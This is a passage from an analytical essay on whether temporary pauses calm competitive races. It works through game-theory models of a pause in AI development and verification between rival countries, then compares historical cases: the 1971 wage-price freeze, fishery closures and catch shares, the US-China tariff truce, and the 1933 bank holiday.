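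For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the game continues after somebody cheats. Suppose a breakout has a probability $k$ of settling the contest, so that the cheater gets 3.2 in every later round as well. The condition becomes $w(1-k) \ge 0.32$. If $k$ is 50%, the weight has to be at least 0.64. If $k$ is above 68%, no weight is high enough, because the threat of future racing does little to deter a country that expects to have won by then. People who believe that the first superintelligence would be decisive therefore have little reason to expect repetition alone to sustain a pause.

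Fudenberg and Koh reach related results in a model that doesn't divide time into rounds. The danger begins when the more capable of two firms passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the two basic ones they compare. When the risk is high, racing forever is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable. In one example of intermediate risk, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down first, so it races. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would pace itself instead.

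In most cases in this model, the firms slow down to the speed of safety research, but if they are already somewhat above the threshold, they stop completely until safety research catches up. If they are too far above it, both prefer to race, because they would lose too much growth while waiting and be in danger throughout. This is discouraging, because the firms furthest beyond what they can safely handle are the least willing to stop.

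Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when firms can hide new models until they deploy them. The longer a model stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm that cheats can build before its rival reacts. At intermediate risk, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if this delay is short enough. At high risk, they can keep to it however long the delay is, because neither firm wants to take the risk even when its rival can't see it cheating.

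### Who would choose to pause?

The payoff table treats the danger of a race as fixed, but racers partly determine it by choosing how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model centred on this choice, and later formal work on AI races builds on that model.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its level of precaution. The teams also have a level of enmity, and at the maximum, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

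The teams in this model cannot pause. One of them always finishes, and only how recklessly it does so can vary. More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. If capability varies over the same range as precaution, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability run a 50% risk of disaster at full enmity and no risk at half enmity. A pause that made rivals less hostile could therefore make the later race safer, even if every team resumed racing.

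More surprisingly, the risk can rise when teams know more about capability. For two teams at full enmity, with capability varying over twice the range of precaution, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing about capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but one that knows its rival is just behind might lose by being careful. With five teams, the risk is 60% without information and about 67% in the other two cases.

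Inspections can help enforce a shared pause, although they also reveal how close the rivals are, which this model suggests is dangerous. The teams in the model have no agreement to enforce, so they can use information only to decide how many safety precautions to skip. Rivals in a shared pause can also use it to catch cheating in time to respond. Inspections that show whether a rival is training a model, but not how good its models are, would give most of that benefit with less of the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

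Roussel and colleagues include the missing option in their model of two states. Four variables determine the model's outcome: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage over the loser, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build one. They measure the harm relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a harm of 2 is twice as large as that benefit. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control.

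The table below uses their formulas to show how large the harm must be for each outcome in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two uncertainty levels they illustrate. The favourite in the last column would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | Evenly matched states | One state a strong favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| The laggard races alone | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
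| Trust problem: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

For evenly matched states, a harm of 1.6 is enough to make a mutual pause stable, but a state would pause while its rival races only if the harm reached 8.9. Between those figures, each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A successful short pause could do the most good in this range.

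When one rival has a clear lead and the level of harm is moderate, the leader is content to pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A mutual pause would be hard to arrange, since the laggard wouldn't keep it even if it trusted the leader completely.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same danger. In its game, the unsafe choice earns a player more in every round, whatever the other player does. If no accident happens, two players who are always unsafe earn 68 each, and two who are always safe earn 59. Both players staying safe is therefore better only if the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%, and a player who is behind may accept a larger risk to catch up.

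Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and that growing concern about AI is making this more likely. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published both the 2023 and the 2025 appeals for a halt. These are reasons to check the inputs to the formulas, though they don't make the formulas wrong.

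The 15% risk is the weakest of them. The paper cites surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction is around 5%, between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and an earlier group put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. The 15% figure is a judgment that falls between these numbers. The forecasts also concern advanced AI in general, while the risk in the model should be the extra danger of racing compared with pausing, which is assumed to be perfectly safe.

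With a 5% risk, evenly matched states need a harm of 2.9, instead of 1.6, before a mutual pause is stable, because racing is less dangerous. But the harm needed for a state to pause while its rival races falls from 8.9 to 5.2. This is because one number in the model determines both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains, so a safer race also gives less of an advantage. In reality, danger and speed could easily vary separately. A state might gain a lot of speed at little risk by buying more chips, and it would then have a stronger motive to race than any of these figures imply.

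Assuming only two players also makes the case for a moratorium look stronger than it is. If two states pause and a third races, each pausing state faces a rival that didn't stop, and the thresholds are much higher in that situation. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would leave less room for a pause, and they acknowledge that real governments contain many actors with their own aims.

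The pause in this model is closer to slow, perfectly careful development than to a halt, because even when both states choose it, one of them eventually wins the race safely. The two states also choose only once. The model can therefore help explain why rivals might start holding back, but not whether they would still do so after a temporary halt expired.

### What inspections have to achieve

Countries that can't count on trust or on a long future can pay for inspections, which Gan's game adds to the payoff table. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then each secretly decides whether to keep the pause. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, which brings both down to the mutual race payoff of 1.0. If it discovers the cheating too late, the cheat keeps its payoff of 3.2.

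Inspections deter cheating only if they are likely enough to discover it in time. If the chance of timely discovery is $q$, cheating is worth $3.2(1-q) + 1.0q$, and it stops being attractive when $q$ reaches 32%. The minimum weight of the future is also 32%, because in both cases the prospect of falling from 3.2 to 1.0 has to cancel an immediate gain of 0.7.

The chance of discovering cheating in time depends on the response window, the time a country has to react to a rival's secret advance before losing its position. If inspectors make $m$ discoveries a month on average when there is cheating to find, their chance of making at least one within a window of $L$ months is $1-e^{-mL}$. For that chance to reach 32%, $mL$ must be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, $m$ must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

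Inspections also have to be cheap enough for both countries to accept. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a mutual race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at $27m$ for each country. Neither will therefore agree to more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Putting the two limits together gives the shortest window at which an agreement can work:

$$L_{\min} = \frac{0.383}{1.5/27} \approx 6.89 \text{ months}.$$

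Deterring a rational rival in this way is much easier than stopping a determined one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. With a 12-month window and the most monitoring both countries would accept, the cheater still succeeds about half the time. Cutting the success rate to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either would accept. A government that isn't sure it has judged its rival's motives correctly might well find the agreement too weak to sign.

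*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification can stabilise an agreement by making it harder for a cheat to build a large lead, which reduces the gain from cheating. The argument holds only as long as nobody compromises the verification system.

### Why the time to respond runs out

During the pause, both countries' AI stays at the same level while their computing power keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and catches up faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower cheats at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it cheats after two years. This is also how long the leader has to respond, assuming it can restart immediately.

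| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Value of a mutual race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to either country, so both would rather race. There is no visible sign of this change, since the leader is exactly as far ahead as on the first day and neither side has cheated.

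The date when cooperation ends is sensitive to the inputs. Cooperation lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if the leader needs two. It also ends at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts.

The terms of an agreement can also make it last longer. Gan considers a verified commitment by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. This makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, without making a race any safer. The payoff from mutual restraint rises from 2.5 to 2.6, the minimum window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gan extrapolated it from a simulation. Matched research lowered the simulated risk of a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%, and Gan applied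 the same proportional cut to the 10% risk he had assumed for the payoff table.

Halving the cost of monitoring does more, even without matched research. It lowers the minimum window to 3.45 months and keeps the pause going until month 31.8. At that point the follower runs out of time to overtake before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies, and adding matched research wouldn't make that date later.

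All of these dates are for a follower that depends heavily on copying the leader. A follower that advances entirely through its own research catches up so soon that, at the original monitoring cost, the pause can't hold even on the first day. If the two countries are level, the result depends on how large a secret lead must be to be decisive. The agreement never works if a six-month lead is enough, but cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if it takes twelve months. A pause among American laboratories, which are closer rivals, would therefore probably need cheaper or faster checks from the start.

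The example also treats being overtaken as a defeat. In Gan's model, however, the leader would still win if it paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the first day. The follower would overtake the leader but then have nobody left to copy, and the leader would pass it after restarting and finish at month 39.6. So the time limit matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use it for an attack or a threat.

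The catastrophe risks in the payoff table are also milder than those in Gan's simulations of the same scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With risks that high, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the simulated chance of catastrophe in a race is only 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth less and the agreement lasts barely three days. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore gives both sides a stronger reason to want the pause, but it can also leave them unwilling to punish anyone who breaks it.

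Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even at dates when the pause can hold. Suppose inspectors have a 40% chance of discovering a cheat in time. If its rival keeps the pause, a country gets 2.3 from cheating, before the cost of monitoring, and 2.5 from keeping the pause too. But if its rival cheats, it gets 0.8 from keeping the pause and 1.0 from racing. Inspections have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and a country that expects its rival to cheat from the first day will still race.

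## Do price freezes, fishing closures and tariff truces outlast their expiry?

An authority that can punish cheating can make all competitors observe a pause, whatever they expect each other to do. President Richard Nixon used that power on 15 August 1971, when he froze American wages and prices for 90 days.

### The wage and price freeze of 1971

Wage and price setting resembles a race because each side moves early to avoid falling behind. Suppose workers expect prices to rise by 6% over the next year and ask for 6% more pay to keep up. Their employers, facing higher wage bills, raise prices by 6%, as the workers expected. If wages and prices had both stayed the same, the workers could have bought just as much. But if only one union accepts a wage freeze and prices still rise by 6%, its members take a real pay cut of nearly 6%.

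If only expectations keep prices rising, inflation is a trust dilemma, and a freeze is a promising remedy. Three months without price or wage increases could persuade unions and firms that others can hold back too, so that they ask for less afterwards. But prices also rise when customers want to buy more than the economy can produce. A firm with more orders than it can fill gains by charging more, whatever other firms do. When a freeze ends, that firm has the same reason to raise its prices as before.

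In a 1971 survey of members of the National Association of Business Economists, nearly 93% of respondents favoured wage and price controls or guidelines. That November, the government replaced the freeze with Phase II, in which government boards limited wage and price increases. The government loosened the rules in January 1973, froze prices again that June for up to 60 days, and let the last general controls lapse in April 1974.

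Gordon (1973), in *The Response of Wages and Prices to the First Two Years*, recalls his earlier finding that by the spring of 1972 the freeze and Phase II had slowed wage growth slightly and price growth markedly, compared with simulations of an economy without controls. Over the following year the pattern seemed to reverse, as prices rose faster than anyone had forecast and wages barely responded.

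Economists can estimate how controls affected prices by fitting an equation for inflation to several decades of data, with extra variables for the period when controls were in force and the period just after they ended. One such equation, fitted to the years 1954 to 1980, implies that controls had lowered the price level by about 3% by the end of 1972. After the controls ended, prices rose back to roughly the level they would have reached without them.

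The estimate is uncertain because the extra variables also capture the effects of anything else unusual in the same months that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. An oil embargo and a surge in food prices hit the American economy around the time the controls ended. Economists can avoid this problem by fitting the equation only to data from before August 1971 and projecting it forward, but this assumes that without the controls the economy would have kept behaving as it had in the 1950s and 1960s.

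A complete rebound also makes the period after a freeze look worse than it is. Suppose that without controls, prices would have been 100 at the end of one year and 106 at the end of the next, but controls held them to 97 at the end of the first. If the controls then end and prices return to 106, they rise by 9.3% in a year instead of the underlying 6%, even though they finish no higher than they would have without controls.

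The reasons to raise prices seem to have persisted through the freeze, and may have grown stronger. Between the last quarter of 1971 and the last quarter of 1972, two common measures of the money supply grew by 8% and 10.6%, while prices across the economy rose by 4.1%. Growing output absorbed some of the extra money, but the authorities were adding to demand while preventing many prices from rising. Spending power therefore built up during the freeze, much as unused chips would during a pause on AI training. This makes the episode a poor test of whether a freeze alone can calm expectations. A government that restrained spending at the same time might have had a smaller rebound, but it would then be hard to tell how much the freeze had contributed.

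### Closed seasons and the race to fish

Fisheries offer many more restarts to study, because a closed season is a moratorium that ends every year. In a typical regulated fishery, managers limit the total catch, open the season, and close it when the fleet reaches the limit. If they judge the limit well and enforce it, the stock survives. But the catch isn't divided among the crews in advance, so each crew tries to land as much as it can before the closure. This race leads crews to spend too much on boats, according to *Slowing the race to fish* by Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith.

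A model by the economists Frances Homans and James Wilen gives the length of the season. Let $X$ be the stock at the start, $Q$ the permitted catch and $E$ the fleet's fishing effort, which grows with the number and power of the boats. Each unit of effort catches a share $q$ of the remaining fish per day. If fishing is the only thing that changes the stock during the season, the stock after $t$ days is

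$$S(t) = Xe^{-qEt}.$$

Managers close the fishery at time $T$, when the fleet has caught $Q$ and the stock is down to $X - Q$. Setting $Xe^{-qET} = X - Q$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{qE}\ln\left(\frac{X}{X-Q}\right).$$

If a fishery has a stock of 100 thousand tonnes, a permitted catch of 20 thousand, and a fleet that catches 1% of the remaining fish each day ($qE = 0.01$), the season lasts $100 \times \ln(1.25)$, or about 22 days. Doubling the fleet's effort shortens the season to about 11 days, and 22 times the original effort shortens it to about one day, with the same total catch. The closure lengthens as the fleet grows, so in a fishery like this a long closure is often a sign of intense competition.

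Crews keep buying bigger boats because a crew gains a lot by doing so when no one else does. Suppose 100 identical boats share the 20 thousand tonnes equally, so each catches 200 tonnes. A larger engine doubles a boat's catching power and costs the value of 50 tonnes of fish each year. The table shows what one boat earns, in tonnes of fish, after paying for any new engine.

| The boat's choice | The other 99 keep small engines | The other 99 buy large engines |
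|---|---|---|
| Keeps its small engine | 200 | 101 |
| Buys a large engine | 346 | 150 |

Buying the engine is profitable whatever the others do, so everyone buys one and ends up with the value of 150 tonnes of fish instead of 200. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A longer closure doesn't change the payoffs, because they depend only on each boat's share of a fixed catch, so crews could obey every closure for decades and still race each time the fishery opens.

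The halibut fishery off Alaska came close to the one-day season in the example. In the early 1970s the commercial season lasted for months, but by the early 1990s managers in the main areas allowed only a few openings a year, each about a day long. Crews went out in dangerous weather because a boat that stayed in port could lose much of its year's income. KPBS (2017) says of short seasons in general that missing one can decide whether a fishing business survives. The catch also arrived all at once, so processors had to freeze most of it.

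In 1995 the United States gave individual owners fixed shares of the permitted catch of Alaskan halibut. The season has since lasted about eight months.

### Why catch shares calmed the race

Under such a system, known as catch shares, a crew knows its quota before the season starts and can fill it whenever it likes. If each boat in the table has a right to 200 tonnes, it earns 200 with a small engine and 150 with a large one, whatever engines the others use, so crews don't have to trust each other. Inspectors still have to check that boats don't exceed their quotas, but an honest crew loses nothing by waiting for better weather or a better price.

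One fishery's history can't rule out other explanations, though. In the formula, raising the permitted catch from 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes lengthens the season from 22 days to 36, even if crews race just as hard. Someone comparing the seasons before and after the change might wrongly attribute the longer season to another reform that managers introduced that year.

In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) compared fisheries that had adopted catch shares with control fisheries, and found that catch shares lengthened fishing seasons. Longer seasons mean that crews spread the same catch over more time, which is fairly direct evidence that they had less reason to hurry. Mongabay (2017) reports that the analysis covered 39 fisheries in the United States, including Alaskan sablefish, Atlantic cod and Gulf of Mexico red snapper. The study left out fisheries managed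 by individual states and those without monthly catch figures, so the result may not apply to them.

Control fisheries are a useful comparison only if the fisheries that adopted catch shares would have followed the same path without them. Birkenbach, writing for NOAA Sea Grant, describes managers turning to catch shares after stocks had declined, seasons had shrunk and fleets had grown too large. Such a fishery might have recovered somewhat from its low point even under the old rules. That possibility seems a more serious problem for a small change in season length than for one like Alaska's, where the season went from a few days to most of the year.

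Some of the racing also moved to other species. The researchers found that crews who catch several species may hurry to land the less valuable ones, which leaves more time to pursue the others carefully. The researchers judged that the benefits still outweighed this drawback. Birkenbach also reports the objection that catch shares concentrate fishing rights among corporations at the expense of small operators. Some competitors can therefore lose their place in a fishery even as the racing slows, which may be why crews who suffer from racing sometimes oppose catch shares.

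Catch shares limit fishing without halting it, and the closures that came before them seem to have done little to prepare crews for restraint. In principle, managers could have introduced catch shares without closing the fishery first. A closure can still help if it preserves the stock until people agree on how to divide the catch.

### The US-China tariff truce

No authority can allot shares to the countries in a trade war. Since May 2025 the United States and China have relied on a series of truces, and so far they have postponed each end date before it arrived.

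On 2 April 2025 the United States announced a 34% import tax, or tariff, on Chinese goods, and China announced a 34% tariff on American goods two days later. Further increases took the rates to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones. In this race, each side raised its rate to gain bargaining power or deny it to the other, and a government that backed down alone would have given that power away.

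In May 2025, American and Chinese negotiators meeting in Geneva agreed that each country would cut its tariffs on the other's goods by 115 percentage points. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal shows that most of this cut came from cancelling the later rounds of increases outright. Of the original 34% tariff, both governments kept 10 points and suspended the other 24 for 90 days. In August they renewed the suspension until 10 November 2025.

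The Nation (Thailand)'s *US, China prolong tariff truce for 90 days* (2025) reported that the August renewal prevented tariffs from returning to 145% and 125%. Under the terms published in May, expiry alone would have restored only the 24 points suspended on each side. Restoring the rest would have needed new decisions, though these might well have followed. A truce that cancels most of an escalation therefore leaves less to return automatically at expiry than one that only suspends it.

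Both sides kept the tariff truce through that summer but turned to other measures against each other. The deal obliged China to lift the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April, but the published terms did not stop either side from adding new ones. The United States extended its export licensing rules to companies majority-owned by firms on its restricted lists, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. On 9 October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals needed for products from smartphones to fighter jets. The United States threatened an additional 100% tariff. The two countries also began charging each other's ships to dock.

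The next deal addressed this displacement by covering the new measures as well as the old tariffs. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, their governments suspended both, mostly for a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the agreement also lists Chinese promises to buy American farm goods, including 25 million tonnes of soybeans in each of the next three years, and to license exports of rare earths.

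### What happened when the year ran out

The truce outlasted its one-year term, which ended on 10 November 2026. Trump and Xi had agreed in September to extend it, though only by two months. The table shows what happened to the main measures.

| Suspended measure | Country that suspended it | Position after 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24-point tariff on American goods | China | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
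| Port fees on American ships | China | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on rare earths announced in October 2025 | China | delayed until 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on Chinese ships and duties on Chinese cranes | United States | suspended through 9 January 2027 |
| 24-point tariff on Chinese goods | United States | gone, because the Supreme Court had struck down its legal basis |

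The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reports the Chinese tariff decision, and Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026) reports the rare-earth delay. Holland & Knight's *USTR Extends Section 301 Maritime Fee, Cargo Handling Equipment Duty Suspension* (2026) covers the American port measures. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises shipping companies, interprets the shorter extension as a way for Washington to keep up pressure in the talks.

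The last row of the table matters most for judging a rebound. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not allow the president to impose tariffs. The ruling stopped the American side of the race in the middle of a truce, and the government began rebuilding its tariffs. It first imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under a law that limits such tariffs to 150 days. *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) describes the search for a more durable replacement before that tariff expired on 24 July.

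Officials turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government tax imports from countries it accuses of unfair trade practices. In July they announced a 12.5% duty on Chinese goods over forced labour, and on 25 November they proposed a 20% tariff over excess manufacturing capacity. Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that the proposal would bring the average effective rate on Chinese goods to about 31%, close to its level before the ruling.

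If the proposal takes effect, the American tariffs will be almost as high as they were before the court removed them about a year earlier. The rivalry with China explains only part of this. The same announcement covered 13 other economies, including the European Union and Switzerland, and Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reports that the administration also wanted to replace the revenue lost after the ruling. Still, the proposal suggests that a year of calmer relations had not persuaded Washington to do without the tariffs.

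China's behaviour changed more. In April 2025 it matched a 34% American tariff within two days. When Washington announced 12.5% duties in July 2026, Beijing condemned them but held off on retaliation (Xu 2026, *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*). Beijing had indicated that it could accept a rate of around 20%, so its restraint may show only that the new, much lower tariffs fell within limits the two sides already understood. The response was still calmer than the April 2025 exchange would have suggested.

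The two governments have also set up a Board of Trade that could outlast the truce. They created it after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that it first met on 13 November. The governments agreed in September to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, and Washington proposed to exempt the goods involved from its new 20% tariff. But the cut had not taken effect by 26 November, when Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026) quoted a Chinese official asking the United States to hurry its internal procedures.

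The two countries have a mixed record on the promises that came with the truce. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had pledged for 2026, but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Its rare-earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war escalated. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Whether any of this broke the truce depends on how broadly one interprets it. Each side can check the other's published tariff rates the same day, but it may not be able to tell whether a slow export licence is a breach or an administrative delay.

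The tariff part of the truce has probably held because tariffs are so visible. A government that restores one a month early gains some revenue but no decisive advantage, and its rival can retaliate within days. The suspended measures also remain ready to use. PortNews' *China extends US-linked ship port fee freeze until January 2027* (2026) notes that China's port fees are still in place on paper, and American officials have threatened to raise the proposed 20% tariff to 40% if the talks break down. The truce works partly because each side can hurt the other, so its survival is weak evidence that either has lost its reasons to fight.

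That balance could shift if the truce lasts. Wu Xinbo, a Fudan University scholar who once advised China's foreign ministry, said China could accept the short extension because the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would have to come back and ask for more (Finance.ua, *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*, 2026). By his reasoning, a truce of several years would be worse for China, since American companies could use it to find other suppliers. Yet according to the American trade representative, cited in the same report, Washington first considered an extension of three to six months while Beijing wanted a longer period of stability. Beijing may expect American alternatives to take many years, or it may value stability more than Wu does.

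## Why did the 1933 bank holiday end a run when trading halts often fail?

A bank run should be one of the easiest races for a temporary halt to calm, because most depositors would rather leave their money in the bank and withdraw it only when they expect others to. This makes a run a trust dilemma with thousands of players. The depositors' worry is reasonable, since a bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods and loses money if it calls in the loans early. The first people in the queue therefore get their money in full, while the last may get nothing.

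### A bank with 100 depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of a bank run, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gave a numerical example. In this example, 100 people each deposit $1. The bank invests the $100 in loans that return $2 per dollar if held to the end, but only $1 if called in early. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money early, and the other 75 can wait. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left among those who wait.

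If only the 25 withdraw early, the bank pays them $32. The other $68 of loans grows to $136, which is $1.81 for each of the 75. Waiting is then better than taking $1.28. But every further early withdrawal leaves less for the people who wait:

| People who try to withdraw early | Payment to someone who waits | Same payment if the bank stops paying after 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 | $1.81 |
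| 50 | $1.44 | $1.81 |
| 60 | $1.16 | $1.81 |
| 70 | $0.69 | $1.81 |
| 79 or more | nothing | $1.81 |

A depositor who expects more than 56 people to withdraw should do the same, even without needing the cash, because waiting would pay less than $1.28. A false newspaper story can start a run. Even depositors who know it is false may withdraw because they think others will believe it.

The last column shows why suspending withdrawals can work. If the bank stops paying after 25 people, anyone who waits gets $1.81 however long the queue is, so patient depositors have no reason to join it and don't need to trust each other to stay out of it. Any cut-off between 25 and 56 also removes the reason to queue. If depositors believe that the bank will suspend withdrawals in time, it never has to turn away anyone who needs cash.

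### Where suspension breaks down

This result requires the bank to know how many people really need cash. If 40 do and it stops paying after 25 people, at least 15 of them go without. A later cut-off helps, but if more than 56 people might need cash, no cut-off can serve them all and still make waiting worthwhile. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when this number is unpredictable, no contract between depositors and a bank that pays in order of arrival can achieve the best possible outcome. Suspension can still be better than leaving the bank open to runs.

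The loans also have to be good. Diamond and Dybvig assume that they are, but suppose the loans return only $1.20 per dollar. After 25 withdrawals, the remaining depositors get $1.09 each, so everyone wants to be among the first 25. Suspension then limits how many people can escape the loss, but depositors still have a reason to hurry. In a real crisis, they often can't tell whether their bank's loans are good.

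Deposit insurance avoids both problems, because the government promises to pay what the bank owes however many people withdraw. The promise is believable because the government can raise taxes to keep it. If the bank is sound and depositors believe the promise, they don't run and the government pays nothing, but if the bank's loans are bad, somebody has to cover the loss.

### The bank holiday of March 1933

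The national bank holiday of 1933 ended a panic that a statewide one had started. On 14 February 1933, the governor of Michigan closed all the banks in the state to keep a large Detroit bank from failing. According to *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009), this confirmed the public's fear that banks were unsafe and set off a national rush for cash. Indiana's governor publicly ruled out a closure to quiet rumours of one, while Maryland's governor announced one on 24 February. Cash in circulation rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. By 4 March, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals.

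Roosevelt then acted quickly:

| March 1933 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday 5 | Roosevelt orders all banks to close for four days from Monday. The stock exchanges close too. |
| Thursday 9 | Congress passes the Emergency Banking Act. Roosevelt extends the closure by three days. |
| Saturday 11 | The Treasury relays Roosevelt's promise to ask Congress to cover the Federal Reserve Banks' losses on emergency loans. |
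| Sunday 12 | Roosevelt explains the reopening in a 15-minute radio address. |
| Monday 13 | Approved banks reopen in the 12 cities that have a Federal Reserve Bank. |
| Tuesday 14 | Approved banks reopen in other cities with clearing houses. |
| Wednesday 15 | Banks in smaller places start to reopen, and the New York Stock Exchange resumes trading. |

The Act let the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, print emergency notes and lend them to banks against their ordinary assets. The emergency notes needed no gold backing, while normal notes needed 40%, and the gold reserve of the Federal Reserve's New York branch had fallen to 24% by 3 March. The Act also let the government put capital into weak banks and appoint conservators to take over those with impaired assets.

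The Treasury promised to license only sound banks. Nobody could properly examine thousands of banks in a week, and Silber quotes the historian Barrie Wigmore's complaint that there were no standards for judging them. But officials did keep many closed, and 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits had still not reopened when the first round of licensing ended on 12 April. A licence also committed the authorities to supporting the bank. The acting head of the agency that supervised national banks later recalled reasoning that if the Federal Reserve agreed to reopen a bank, it would have to back that bank completely.

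No law guaranteed deposits that week, but Silber argues that the Act amounted to a full guarantee for the reopened banks and that informed people understood this. On 11 March a *New York Times* headline read "Deposit Guarantee Seen in Bank Law". Silber thinks Roosevelt's address reassured most Americans, who didn't read that newspaper, while the Act satisfied the bankers and journalists who could have exposed an empty promise.

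### Did the closure or the guarantee end the run?

When the banks reopened, people queued to put their money back. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion of the $1.78 billion they had taken out since early February. Cash in circulation had barely changed in the same weeks of the previous three years, so this was not a seasonal pattern. The emergency notes soon looked redundant because the banks needed so few of them.

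Share prices are weaker evidence. The Dow Jones index rose 15.34% on 15 March from its last close on 3 March. Silber calculates that this was about twice the typical movement over eight trading days, so it was probably more than chance. But investors had other good news that week, including a bill to cut federal spending by $500 million. Wigmore and Peter Temin, another economic historian, credit the market's recovery that year to the falling dollar instead, and describe the first month as quiet. That description is hard to reconcile with the jump on 15 March, though one day's prices don't show what drove the market until July.

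The cash figures show that the whole package worked, but the closure, the licences, the Act and the speech all came within eight days. Michigan's experience helps to separate their effects, because it had a closure with no guarantee behind it, and the run spread. Federal deposit insurance later provided a guarantee without a closure. It began in January 1934, at first covering up to $2,500 per account. Bank suspensions fell from an average of 1,699 a year from 1930 to 1932 to 45 a year from 1934 to 1940, though some of that improvement would have come anyway, since many of the weakest banks had already gone.

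It therefore seems to have been mainly the guarantee that calmed depositors. The closure still helped by stopping the drain of cash and gold while Congress changed the law, printers produced the notes and officials chose which banks to back. If the banks had reopened on 10 March with nothing changed, depositors would have had the same reason to withdraw as a week earlier.

### Banning bets against bank shares

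In September 2008, regulators tried to stop a rush to sell bank shares by banning short selling. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less. Officials believed short sellers were driving prices down further than the banks' condition justified. The United States banned short sales of financial shares for about three weeks, and many other countries imposed their own bans.

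These bans began and ended on different dates and covered different shares, so researchers could compare banned shares with exempt ones. Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, did so with daily data on 16,491 shares in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009. They looked mainly at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share at the same moment. A wide spread makes trading expensive.

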